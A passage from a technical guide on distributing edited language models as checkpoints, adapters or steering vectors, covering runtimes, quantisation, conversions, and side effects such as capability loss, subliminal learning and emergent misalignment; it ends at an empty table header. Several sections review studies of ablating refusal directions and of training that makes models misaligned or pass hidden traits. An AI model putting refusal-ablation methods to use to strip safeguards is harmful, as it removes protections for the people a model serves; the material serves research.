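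## Running the changed model in different inference software

An owner who has made a model's answers shorter can share the change as a complete edited checkpoint, an adapter for the original weights, or a vector that software adds to the activations. The inference runtime, the program that loads the model and generates text, determines which of these will work. Some runtimes reject a file they can't use, but others load it and produce the wrong behaviour without an error message.

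### Checkpoint, adapter or vector

Nearly any runtime that can run the original model can also run an edited checkpoint, because only the numbers in the file have changed. The main exception is an edit that adds a bias to a model without biases. The user has to download the whole model again and can't switch the change off or adjust its strength. A server that offers both the original and the edited version has to hold two complete models in memory.

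An adapter is a much smaller download for someone who already has the original model. For each changed matrix, the runtime computes

*Wz* + *s*·*B*(*Az*)

where *B* and *A* are the adapter's two thin matrices and *s* is its scale. Setting *s* to 0 gives the original model, and 0.5 gives half the change. The server program of llama.cpp, a runtime for ordinary computers, lets the user set a scale for each adapter when starting it.

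vLLM, a runtime for servers with many users, treats each adapter as if it were a separate model. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that a user selects one by name with each request, and that the server can process requests for the original model and for several adapters in parallel. One customer could therefore get short answers while another gets long ones from the same copy of the weights. The page describes no scale setting, but the owner can multiply *B* by 0.5 in advance and save the result as a second adapter.

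The scale is especially useful for an ablation stored as an adapter, with *B* = −*d* and *A* = *d*ᵀ*W*. A scale of 1 removes the component of the matrix's output along *d*, 0.5 removes half of it, and 2 reverses its sign. A scale of −0.5 gives *W* + 0.5*dd*ᵀ*W*, which amplifies the component by half. The owner of the long-winded model could therefore calculate an ablation adapter for the brevity direction and load it with a negative scale to strengthen brevity.

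Steering vectors are the smallest of the three, but the runtime needs code that changes activations. In llama.cpp they are called control vectors, and the user can set their scale and range of layers at startup. Changing them later is less convenient than changing an adapter. In a request listed on the site Good First Issue, a llama.cpp user reported having to restart the server and reload the model after every change to a vector's scale, and asked for the kind of control the server already offered for adapters.

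### How large each file is

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, an MLP width of 14,336 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. It has 8.03 billion weights, so at 16 bits (two bytes) each the checkpoint takes 16.1 GB.

To store an ablation as an adapter, the owner saves *d* and *d*ᵀ*W* for each of the 65 output matrices. The length of *d*ᵀ*W* is the number of columns in *W*:

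- 32 attention output matrices: 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers
- 32 MLP down-projections: 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 numbers
- the token embedding, with a column for each token: 128,256 numbers
- a copy of *d* for each matrix: 65 × 4,096 = 266,240 numbers

The total is 984,320 numbers, or 2.0 MB at 16 bits each. This is about one eight-thousandth of the checkpoint's size, but it contains the same edit.

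| What the owner ships | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Edited checkpoint at 16 bits | 8.03 billion | 16.1 GB |
| Edited checkpoint at 4.5 bits per weight | 8.03 billion | 4.5 GB |
| LoRA adapter of rank 16 for all attention and MLP matrices | 41.9 million | 84 MB |
| Ablation as rank-one updates | 984,320 | 2.0 MB |
| Control vectors for 31 layers at 32 bits | 126,976 | 0.5 MB |
| One direction at 16 bits | 4,096 | 8 kB |

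The second row assumes four bits for each weight and a 16-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. The LoRA figure assumes that the key and value matrices in the attention modules produce 1,024 numbers each, as in Llama 3 8B. An adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so the rank-64 adapters in the character experiment by Maiya and colleagues would take 336 MB if they covered the same matrices. A distilled adapter is many times larger than an ablation, but still small compared with the model.

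### What each runtime accepts

The table compares four runtimes. Transformers is Hugging Face's Python library for training and running models. llamafile packages llama.cpp as a single program. It passes llama.cpp's options through, according to *CLI Arguments and Flags* in its documentation.

| Runtime | Edited checkpoint | LoRA adapter | Steering vector | Extra bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
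| Transformers | Yes | Yes, with the PEFT library | With added code | If the model's code has a place for them; Llama's has optional ones |
| llama.cpp | Yes, in GGUF format | Yes, with a scale | Yes, by addition | If the model's code has a place for them, but not in an adapter |
| llamafile | As in llama.cpp | As in llama.cpp | As in llama.cpp | As in llama.cpp |
| vLLM | Yes | Yes, selected per request | With added code | If the model's code has a place for them |

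The last column matters for constant addition because the constant is stored in a bias. If the file format or the runtime's code for that model doesn't support a bias where one is needed, the owner has to use a steering vector or train the change into the existing matrices.

Transformers and vLLM normally load weights in the safetensors format, while llama.cpp uses GGUF. An adapter made with PEFT, the usual library for training adapters, therefore has to be converted before llama.cpp can load it. An adapter for llama.cpp can contain only pairs of thin matrices. The program ignores any trained changes to normalisation layers, and stops with an error if the adapter refers to a matrix that the model does not have.

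The options also change between versions of llama.cpp. In Debian's manual page, users repeat an option for each adapter and type the scale as a separate argument, whereas in the newer server documentation they put several adapters in one list and join each file name to its scale with a colon. Control vectors didn't work with every model type until build b8416, which added them to the remaining ones, including Qwen3.5, according to NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416*.

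Many runtimes accept adapters only for certain matrices, so a "yes" in the table does not always mean full support. According to Modular's *LoRA adapters*, its MAX runtime accepts them only for Llama 3 models, and only for the query, key, value and output matrices in attention. Qualcomm's *LoRAX Support with vLLM* lists the same four matrices for vLLM on Qualcomm's AI processors.

An ablation adapter would not work properly on either system. Both could apply only the 32 attention output matrices out of the adapter's 65, so the MLPs would continue to write along *d*. An edited checkpoint is the reliable choice for ablation. Distillation can accommodate the restriction more easily, because the owner can train an adapter that changes only the permitted matrices.

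The token embedding is the matrix for which runtimes most often lack adapter support. llama.cpp accepts adapters for it, and vLLM's programming reference lists a component for them. But according to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Support for Deploying 4-bit Fine-Tuned Model with LoRA on vLLM*, vLLM does not support embedding adapters for models quantised with GPTQ, a common compression method.

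The embedding is only one of the 65 matrices, but if it is left unedited, the effect lasts through every layer. If the embedding writes a component of 2 along *d*, the edited modules after it don't change that component, so it is still 2 at the last layer. The owner could supply an edited embedding table with the original model, but in this example the table alone takes 1.05 GB.

Software that distributes requests among runtimes can add its own restrictions. The *LoRA Adapters* page in NVIDIA's Dynamo documentation lists adapters as fully supported with vLLM, in progress with SGLang, and not yet supported with TensorRT-LLM. These entries apply to each runtime when used through Dynamo, not when run alone.

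An adapter for a mixture-of-experts model has to cover every expert. vLLM supports two layouts for such adapters, one with separate matrices for each expert and one that stacks all the experts together. If a server is set up to use both, the user has to declare each adapter's layout. vLLM does not check the declaration, so an adapter declared with the wrong layout loads without an error and the model produces garbage.

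vLLM also has a setting that restricts all adapters to chosen types of matrix in order to improve speed. Someone who used it to keep only the attention outputs would cut an ablation in half. A comparison with the edited checkpoint on the same prompts would reveal both problems.

### Using a vector for the wrong operation

llama.cpp's control vectors add and do not project. At each selected layer, the program adds the vector, multiplied by its scale, to the residual stream at every token position, whatever the activation contains. *Package {llamaR}*, the manual for a library that makes llama.cpp available in the R programming language, likewise describes a control vector as a fixed direction added over a range of layers. The program has no control-vector option for removing whatever component is already there.

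If someone measures a direction *d* for ablation but loads it as a control vector with a scale of −1, the program subtracts *d* from every activation. A component of 2 along *d* becomes 1, where ablation would make it 0, and a component of 0 becomes −1. Over ten layers, the program subtracts 10 in total, ignoring how later layers respond, so an activation that had none of the behaviour ends up far below zero. A brevity direction used this way could make answers incoherent, or longer than they would be under ablation.

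The opposite mistake is to use a vector made for addition in the projection formula. A difference-of-means vector such as *v* = (3, 4) has a length of 5, and this length determines how strong the addition is. Projection requires a vector of length one. For the activation *h* = (2, 1), the correct projection, with *d* = (0.6, 0.8), leaves a component of 0. If the editor uses *v* without rescaling it, the calculation becomes

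*h* − *v*(*v*ᵀ*h*) = (2, 1) − 10 × (3, 4) = (−28, −39)

The component along *d* goes from 2 to −48. Rescaling *v* fixes the numerical problem, but projection still removes the component, and the vector's author may have meant to increase it. Many control-vector files also contain a different vector for each layer, but an exact ablation in the weights needs the same direction in every layer.

llama.cpp checks that a control vector is as wide as the model's residual stream. This doesn't show that the vector came from the same model, since many models are 4,096 wide. A vector file should therefore be accompanied by the name of the model, the intended operation, the layers and the scale that its author tested.

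### How quantisation affects an edit

Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight as one of a small number of permitted values. A four-bit format has 16 values, and a scaling factor adjusts them for each block of weights. If the permitted values are 0.25 apart, a weight of 0.64 becomes 0.75 and a weight of 0.16 becomes 0.25.

Rounding after an ablation restores a little of what the edit removed. In the two-number example, the edited matrix had the rows (0.64, 0.16) and (−0.48, −0.12). Rounding to multiples of 0.25 changes them to (0.75, 0.25) and (−0.50, 0). For *z* = (1, 1), the module then writes (1.0, −0.5), which has a component of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 along *d*. The component was 2.0 before the ablation, so rounding restored a tenth of it.

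A rough calculation gives a similar figure for a real model. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a typical entry of *d* is 1/√4,096 = 1/64. If the matrix writes about as much along *d* as along any other direction, ablation changes a typical weight by σ/64, where σ is the typical size of a weight. If the 16 values of a four-bit format are evenly spaced from −2.5σ to 2.5σ, they are σ/3 apart, so the change is about a twentieth of a rounding step.

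Most of the weights will therefore round to the same value with or without the edit, but about one in twenty crosses the midpoint between two permitted values and moves by a whole step. Together these moves reproduce most of the edit. Before rounding, the ablated matrix writes nothing along *d*, so any component along *d* after rounding comes from the rounding errors. For steps of σ/3, a typical error is about 0.1σ. If the errors are independent, their combination along *d* is also about 0.1σ, a tenth of what the matrix wrote before ablation. With eight bits it would be less than one hundredth.

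The owner should edit the 16-bit weights and quantise them afterwards. If the file is already quantised, each weight is exactly at a permitted value, such as 0.50. If the edit changes this weight to 0.48, rounding it again in the same way returns it to 0.50. Typical changes are much smaller than half the gap between permitted values, so almost every weight goes back to where it was and the edit nearly disappears.

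This is not always possible, because developers release some models only in low precision. For example, OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025 with the experts' weights, which make up most of the model, in a four-bit format. The owner of such a model can convert the weights to 16 bits before editing, but the file will be much larger. If the runtime supports adapters for the quantised format, the owner can instead leave the weights unchanged and store the change in a separate 16-bit adapter. The adapter should be calculated from the quantised weights it will run with, because an adapter calculated from other weights would leave behind the part of the difference between the two sets of weights that lies along *d*.

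Steering vectors avoid this problem because they do not change the stored weights. llama.cpp can measure one on a compressed model, and the instructions for its *cvector generator* use a four-bit version of Llama 3 as an example. The vector then matches the activations of the model that will use it, including the effects of rounding.

The best-known evidence that quantisation can undo a change comes from unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, trained models to forget selected material without losing their general abilities. At full precision, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, compared with 83% after four-bit quantisation. The researchers attribute this to cautious training, which changes the weights so little that the original and unlearned weights can round to the same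 values.

Distillation may be vulnerable for the same reason, particularly if the owner uses a low learning rate to protect the model's other abilities. But the experiments tested recall of forgotten material rather than a tendency such as brevity, and they used models changed by training rather than ablation. It is an open question whether a distilled brevity adapter would lose as much, and the answer could depend on whether the owner merges the adapter before quantisation or keeps it separate.

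For ablation, the calculation above suggests that most of the effect should survive if the owner edits the weights first and rounds them afterwards. 10a Labs counted thousands of compressed copies of altered models, so people routinely distribute them in this form, but the count does not measure how much of the behaviour changed back. Zhu and Khalili say that their edited checkpoints work with existing quantisation software, but a file can be quantised without error and still behave differently. The owner should therefore measure answer length again on the quantised file.

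### From run-time code to weights

An owner whose users have different runtimes may need to convert a change from one form to another. Some conversions are exact. If run-time code replaces what a module reads, *h*, with *Mh* + *c*, Zhu and Khalili show that the next matrix can absorb the change:

*W*(*Mh* + *c*) = (*WM*)*h* + *Wc*

The new matrix is *WM*, and the constant *Wc* goes into the bias. The change has to go into every matrix that reads the same copy of the stream, such as the query, key and value matrices of an attention module. It affects only that module, because the stream continues unchanged to the next one. The paper also restricts the difference between *M* and the identity matrix to a low-rank form, so the owner can ship the matrix part of the change as an adapter instead of a complete checkpoint. If the two factors that make up this difference have eight columns each, the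 adapter has rank at most 16.

Distillation from a steered teacher is the most general way to convert a run-time change into a change in weights. It works even for steering rules that no linear layer can store, and it doesn't need a new bias, because training can approximate the effect with the model's existing matrices. The student's weights can go into an ordinary checkpoint or an adapter, but how closely the student matches the steered teacher depends on the training.

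### From prompts to weights

Training is not the only way to move an instruction from the prompt to the weights. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, calculate the change from the model's activations. Let *a* be what the MLP receives at some token without the instruction, and *a* + δ what it receives with it. If *W* is the MLP's first matrix, adding

Δ = *W*δ*a*ᵀ/‖*a*‖²

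reproduces the effect of the instruction on this matrix. Since *a*ᵀ*a* = ‖*a*‖², we get (*W* + Δ)*a* = *Wa* + *W*δ = *W*(*a* + δ). The residual stream also carries δ past the MLP, so the method adds δ to the bias of the MLP's last layer.

This patch is exact for one token only, because δ and *a* are different at the next. Mazzawi and colleagues therefore look for one patch that fits many tokens as well as possible. The best fixed vector is the average of the δs, which is the same difference of means that researchers use for steering. The best fixed matrix comes from a least-squares calculation, which minimises the total squared error over the examples:

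Δ = (sum of *W*δ*a*ᵀ over all examples) × (sum of *aa*ᵀ over all examples)⁻¹

The procedure goes layer by layer, comparing the original model given the instruction with the patched model run without it. The researchers also penalised large changes to keep the matrix from fitting the examples too closely.

The method was tested on Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model. Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic tasks. The table shows accuracy with the written instruction and with the patch alone.

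| Task | Original model with instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply or add a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recall entries from an invented dictionary of 32 items | 100% | 91% |

The paper describes the translation and capital-city results as highly comparable to prompting. This is fair for translation, but the patched model got two-fifths fewer capitals right. Results for the invented dictionaries became much worse when the questions were formatted differently from the examples used to calculate the patch.

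In the test closest to a change of style, the model had to rewrite toxic comments politely. About 91% of the original comments were toxic, compared with 6.7% of the rewrites with the instruction and 6.2% with the patch. But the patched model's rewrites were less similar to the reference answers, with a similarity score of 62.2 instead of 68.1. Brevity may be harder to capture this way, because an instruction to be brief probably matters most where an answer could end, and an average over all tokens gives those points little weight.

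Adding a bias is again a practical problem because it changes the model's usual file format. For the dictionary task, Mazzawi and colleagues avoid this by putting the vector into the MLP's down-projection.

### From trained weights to steering vectors

The reverse conversion starts with trained adapters. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn each adapter into a vector, so that a user can combine several behaviours by adding their vectors. Let *h*(*s*) be an activation when the adapter has the scale *s*. For small values of *s*,

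*h*(*s*) ≈ *h*(0) + *s* × (rate of change of *h* at *s* = 0)

The rate of change is a vector, and adding a multiple of it is ordinary activation steering. The vector differs from prompt to prompt, so the method averages it over a set of sample activations.

Both steps introduce errors. The approximation leaves out the curvature of *h*(*s*). Its error is at most proportional to *s*², so halving the scale reduces the limit on the error to a quarter or less. Averaging removes differences between prompts, which matter more when the adapter's effect depends strongly on the input.

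Converting an ablation adapter to a vector replaces projection, which subtracts a different amount for each prompt, with the addition of a constant. In the invented brevity measurements, the component along *d* was 6.4 for brief prompts and 1.4 for long ones. If a single module writes all of it, the adapter subtracts 6.4 in one case and 1.4 in the other, leaving 0 in both. With equal numbers of brief and long prompts, the average is 3.9, so the converted vector is −3.9*d*. Adding it leaves components of 2.5 and −2.5, so the two kinds of prompt still differ by 5, as they did before the change.

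Kunda and colleagues also propose HeRD-Merging, a way to merge adapters that keeps these errors small. It adds trained corrections for combinations of behaviours and adjusts their strength to limit the curvature and the variation between prompts. They report that the resulting vectors control single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods, and that the merged adapters perform about as well as those from standard merging methods.

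The owner of the long-winded model can this way train a brevity adapter once and also supply a small vector for llama.cpp. The method can calculate a vector for every layer that has an adapter, but loading them all at full strength would exaggerate the change. The vector for layer 20, for example, already includes the effect of the adapters in the 19 layers before it, so adding those layers' vectors too would count that effect repeatedly.

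## What else changes in the model

Ablation and distillation both change more than the intended behaviour. Ablation removes everything that lies along the chosen direction, including the effects of unintended differences between the prompts used to measure it. Distillation can teach the student model any pattern in the teacher's outputs, including ones that nobody noticed.

### Directions that carry something else

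Suppose that a residual stream of two numbers uses the first for brevity and the second for arithmetic. An editor measures the brevity direction, but many of the prompts for brief answers happen to be sums, so difference of means gives *d* = (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). An activation from an arithmetic problem, with no tendency to brevity, is (0, 1). Its component along *d* is 0.6, so ablation changes it to

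(0, 1) − 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.48, 0.64)

The activation has lost over a third of its arithmetic component. It has also moved away from brevity, although it had none to remove.

One remedy is to clean the direction before the edit by removing what it shares with other abilities. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) did this to a direction for politically sensitive topics, reducing its overlap with mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety from about 7% to almost zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues had used a similar projection to separate false refusals from true ones. Frank recorded results for both the raw and cleaned directions in only one model, where the refusal rates were identical. Cleaning therefore did not weaken the edit in that model, but Frank's comparison does not show whether it protected the model's mathematical ability.

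Estimates of overlap also depend on the prompts. Frank compared the political direction with the direction for safety refusals, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In an early layer of GLM-4-9B, the similarity was 0.93 when the political prompts covered a few narrow topics and 0.16 when they covered a broader range. In Yi-1.5-9B, the similarity fell from 0.83 to 0.06 when Frank increased the safety prompts from 8 pairs to 120. A small sample can therefore make unrelated behaviours seem entangled.

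### Capability loss after ablation

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared programs that ablate refusal and tested what else their edits changed. The largest changes were on GSM8K, a collection of multi-step school mathematics problems. The table shows the three models for which Young also had the unedited model's score, each edited with three programs.

| Model | Original GSM8K accuracy | Range after the edits |
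|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% to 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 47.6% to 48.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | 52.1% to 72.4% |

The paper summarises these changes as a range from +1.51 to −18.81 percentage points. Both extremes come from Yi-1.5-9B, edited with different programs. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and Young ran each edit only once, so the gain may well be due to chance. The loss is much too large for sampling error to explain.

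Young suggests that mathematics and refusal may depend on some of the same parts of the model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two programs edited the same model with almost no loss in mathematics. But the paper gives refusal rates for only one of the programs, so those two may also have removed less refusal.

The edit that reduced Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score by 18.81 points took only about 1.5 points off its score on each of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). GSM8K problems take several steps, and one wrong number can make the final answer wrong, so small disturbances have more chances to matter.

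*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a later study of larger and newer models, tested 42 edited versions of ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Each version's average score on five capability benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and differences of one or two points are within the noise. Losses in particular skills were sometimes larger. One of the 42 versions lost 13.2 points on a programming test, and a control edit outside this group lowered its model's score on another by 53 points.

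Some of the other changes may be welcome. In 41 of the 42 edited models, refusals of harmless requests also fell.

### Removing censorship does not supply facts

An edited model may answer a question it used to refuse, but it may still get the answer wrong. Frank studied this using political censorship. Some models from Chinese developers refuse or deflect questions about subjects such as the 1989 killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square. Frank measured a direction from 24 sensitive questions and 24 matched questions about other subjects, then ablated it at run time in four models.

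In Qwen3-8B, Frank multiplied the subtracted part by strengths from 2 to 20. A strength of 1 would remove the component exactly, but these higher strengths reverse it, so a component of 2 becomes −2 at strength 2, −14 at strength 8 and −38 at strength 20. Most refusals persisted at strength 2 and none remained at 8. At 20, the text became less coherent.

Some of the questions that Frank used to choose the strength were also in the test. A repeat of the test with separate questions again produced few refusals, but the unedited model had not refused any of those questions, so the repeat adds little evidence.

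For the other three models, from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Microsoft, people rated 53% of the answers accurate and another 22% partly accurate after the edit, compared with 47% and 16% before it. No edited version substituted a different historical event. But each condition had only 32 answers, and the number of accurate ones rose only from 15 to 17. Because these models already gave many accurate answers before the edit, the results are better evidence that the edit did little harm than that it uncovered hidden knowledge.

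After political ablation, Qwen3-8B invented answers. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and 20% gave the wrong date. Only 1% were accurate, and most of the rest were garbled or too vague to be about any particular event. The paper states that 72% of the answers contained a wrong event or date, but those two categories add up to 59%. The total comes close to 72% only if vague answers are included.

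Frank concludes that the political direction in Qwen3-8B also encodes factual knowledge about the topic. But the high ablation strengths may instead have changed the activations so much that the model could no longer process the question properly. Ablating the safety-refusal direction in the same model produced no wrong events, which makes the second explanation less likely, but a test at strength 1 would distinguish the two explanations more clearly.

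Unlike distillation, ablation cannot give a model knowledge it lacks, because the edited matrix *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W* depends only on *W* and *d*, and *d* comes from the model's own activations.

Ablating refusal may also leave a model's slant in place. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared two models with public versions in which other people had ablated refusal. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, scored each model by whether it accepted statements consistent with Taiwan's constitutional position or with that of the People's Republic of China (PRC). The ablated Qwen model no longer refused questions about 1989, and its score moved somewhat towards Taiwan's position. But it still affirmed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the PRC, and it used official PRC names for the events of 1989 as its own terms. A four-sentence system prompt changed its answers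 much more than the ablation had.

Brevity has a similar limit. Removing a tendency to pad answers does not teach a model which facts a short answer needs.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, the owner can read the training answers and discard the bad ones, but reading them does not always show what the student will learn. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. As Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too, even though filtering had removed any reference to the trait. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

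Part of the signal can lie in how often each number occurs. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number the teacher would have written with one drawn at random according to the teacher's frequencies. These sequences still transmitted 40 to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models about six times as large. A filter that checks examples one at a time cannot detect such a pattern.

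Blank and colleagues explain subliminal learning in terms of activation steering. The teacher's instruction to hold a preference shifts its activations by a roughly constant vector, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns a similar vector because this helps it predict those numbers, and the vector also affects its answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers ablated the vector from the teacher but left its instruction in place, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

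Other experiments used teachers steered with different vectors, including one for concise answers. In these, the students always learned the vector, but their ordinary behaviour changed only if the vector clearly affected the teacher's ordinary answers. The same vector generally means something different in another model, which would explain why a shared base matters.

Context distillation always meets this condition, because the teacher and student are the same model. If the teacher's prompt includes a company's persona as well as an instruction to be brief, the student may pick up some of the persona even from answers that never mention it. The safest teacher prompt therefore contains only the wanted instruction.

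Later experiments suggest that teacher and student don't strictly need the same starting weights, but that transfer is much weaker without them. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student showed a stronger preference than every student trained on neutral data. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Some preference also passed between Pythia and OLMo.

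*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested larger models by training them on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Each setting had only one run. The paper also cites research in which traits passed between model families through filtered natural language. An owner teaching brevity would use data more like that than like number sequences. Choosing a teacher from another family reduces the risk but does not remove it.

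A student can also pick up the teacher's preferences when it trains on its own text. Tang and colleagues found that this method, on-policy distillation, transmitted preferences in fewer steps than training on numbers the teacher generated, because the teacher's probabilities contain more information than its finished text.

Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It does not always require LoRA, though, since Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a small model. The effect can also weaken when the system prompt used in training is removed. One of Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt.

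### Broad changes after narrow training

Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentions. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

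One explanation is that the model already represents various kinds of character, and that training on bad examples strengthens the harmful ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that such training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four released models. Steering individual features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought the rate in misaligned models almost back to normal.

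Nadaf measured a small set of "persona" directions in a Qwen model before any harmful training, using identical answers presented once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. Projecting out these directions throughout training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out an equal number of random directions had no effect.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but it comes from one model, and the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf's comparison of insecure and educational code did not reproduce the difference Betley and colleagues found. If anything, the educational version produced slightly more misaligned answers.

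Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt's activation was from the average activation of the training prompts in the model before training. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after training, with a mean rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Changing only the format of the training examples reduced the effect by an average of 52.5%.

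When Li and colleagues took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and ablated it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. Anyone trying to reverse a side effect by ablation therefore has to measure the direction in the affected model.

Both accounts trace the spread to how the model represented its inputs before training. A similar spread can be useful, as in *CRISP*, where training on mathematics problems also shortened answers about science. But if an owner's short training answers leave out warnings, the student may become less careful on other subjects too. None of these studies tested brevity, so this risk is unproven but worth checking for.

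### Forgetting

Training can also weaken abilities the student already had. The loss measures only how the student does on the training text, so it does not protect abilities that this text does not use. In *CRISP*, one model lost 11.6 points on a difficult mathematics test after brevity training. This may not be forgetting in the strict sense, since a model that writes less of its working may make more mistakes.

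Tang and colleagues provide a clearer example. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the model's average loss per token, on a large general collection of text. A higher value means that the model predicts text less well. When they trained the students only on the teacher's single most likely token at each position, every student's perplexity rose to more than five times that of the original model. Training this way pushes the student to put more and more probability on one token, even where several continuations are reasonable. The model had only 160 million weights, and the setting was extreme.

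In another of their experiments, students trained longer on number sequences also became worse at predicting general text. Students trained on neutral numbers deteriorated in much the same way without acquiring a preference, so the training itself caused the decline. An owner can reduce it by stopping early, or by adding ordinary prompts with the unchanged model as the teacher, so that the training loss also penalises unwanted changes.

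### Testing for side effects

A quick way to check for other changes is to measure the KL divergence between the original and changed models on prompts unrelated to the edit. Many ablation programs calculate it only for the first token of each answer. In Young's earlier comparison, an edit to Mistral 7B had a first-token divergence of 0.317 and lowered its GSM8K score by 0.15 points. An edit to Yi-1.5-9B had a lower divergence, 0.248, but lowered its score by 18.81 points. Across 56 changed models in Young's later study, first-token divergence had almost no correlation with the change in capability (−0.03).

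The first token is especially uninformative about brevity. An edited model may begin its answer exactly as before and stop three paragraphs earlier. A better measure takes an answer *y* that the original model wrote and averages, over its tokens,

log *p*(original)(*y*) − log *p*(changed)(*y*)

This measure had a correlation of −0.48 with capability change, so larger divergences tended to accompany larger losses. A small but important error can still have little effect on it. If the changed model halves the probability of one correct digit in a 100-token answer and leaves the rest alone, that adds log 2 = 0.69 at one position but only 0.007 to the average. The measure also rises when a brevity edit works as intended, because the changed model assigns lower probability to the rest of a long answer. The owner should therefore include questions whose answers were already short.

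Capability benchmarks show harm only in the skills they cover. Yi-1.5-9B would have seemed nearly unharmed on MMLU and HellaSwag alone, and none of the benchmarks in Young's earlier comparison tested long conversations. Some benchmarks require a fixed answer format, so a model that has learned to leave out its working or its final "Answer:" line may lose points for formatting. Reading a sample of the failed answers helps to distinguish this from a loss of ability.

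The owner should also check related behaviours, such as whether a model trained to be brief still gives necessary warnings, asks for missing information and writes a long essay on request. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that student models sometimes acquire a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's, so a test for the original trait alone could miss the change.

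Testing opposite versions of a question also helps. Ko found that the ablated version of NVIDIA's Bolt model agreed more often with statements on both sides of the Taiwan dispute. If the test had used statements from only one side, the result would have looked like a change of opinion. These checks can find only the changes someone thinks to look for, and only in the contexts tested. For example, Nief and colleagues' student model, which loved wolves, would have seemed almost normal in tests without the system prompt.

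A control edit helps show whether the direction itself caused a change. The editor repeats the ablation with a random direction, and if the same side effect appears, almost any disturbance to the model may be enough to produce it. Frank also used sentiment and formality directions as controls. Across five models, the control edits changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 points.

However, ablating a random direction is a weak control. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, the component of an activation along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it changes very little. The component along a measured direction can be much larger. A fairer control changes the activation by the same amount as the ablation being tested.

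A distillation experiment needs a neutral-data control, which is a second student trained on the same prompts but with answers from a model that lacks the trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used this design to test whether a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions could pass on its skill at counting letters. The teacher scored 97.6%. A student from the same base model improved after training on the teacher's answers, while a control student trained on the untuned model's answers stayed at the original 26.6%. A student from a different base model did not improve.

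The neutral-data control isolates the effect of the teacher's trait, but it doesn't reveal damage that both students share. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, both students had become worse at predicting general text, so comparing them only with each other would have suggested little or no forgetting. To detect shared damage, the owner also has to compare both students with the original model.

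## Whether the change survives further training

Someone who downloads a model that was changed to give short answers may train it again, perhaps on a company's customer-service records. That training could bring back the long answers, or another habit that an earlier owner removed, even if nobody intends it.

Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five chat models to ablate refusal or amplify brevity, then tested whether the change survived further training. They trained each edited model in one of two ways, allowing every weight to change. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce about 262,000 answers from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model wrote its own answers to prompts from an Anthropic collection, and training favoured the answers a separate reward model scored highly.

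### Edited models after training

The table shows the refusal rate on harmful requests and the mean length, in tokens, of answers to prompts that asked for brevity.

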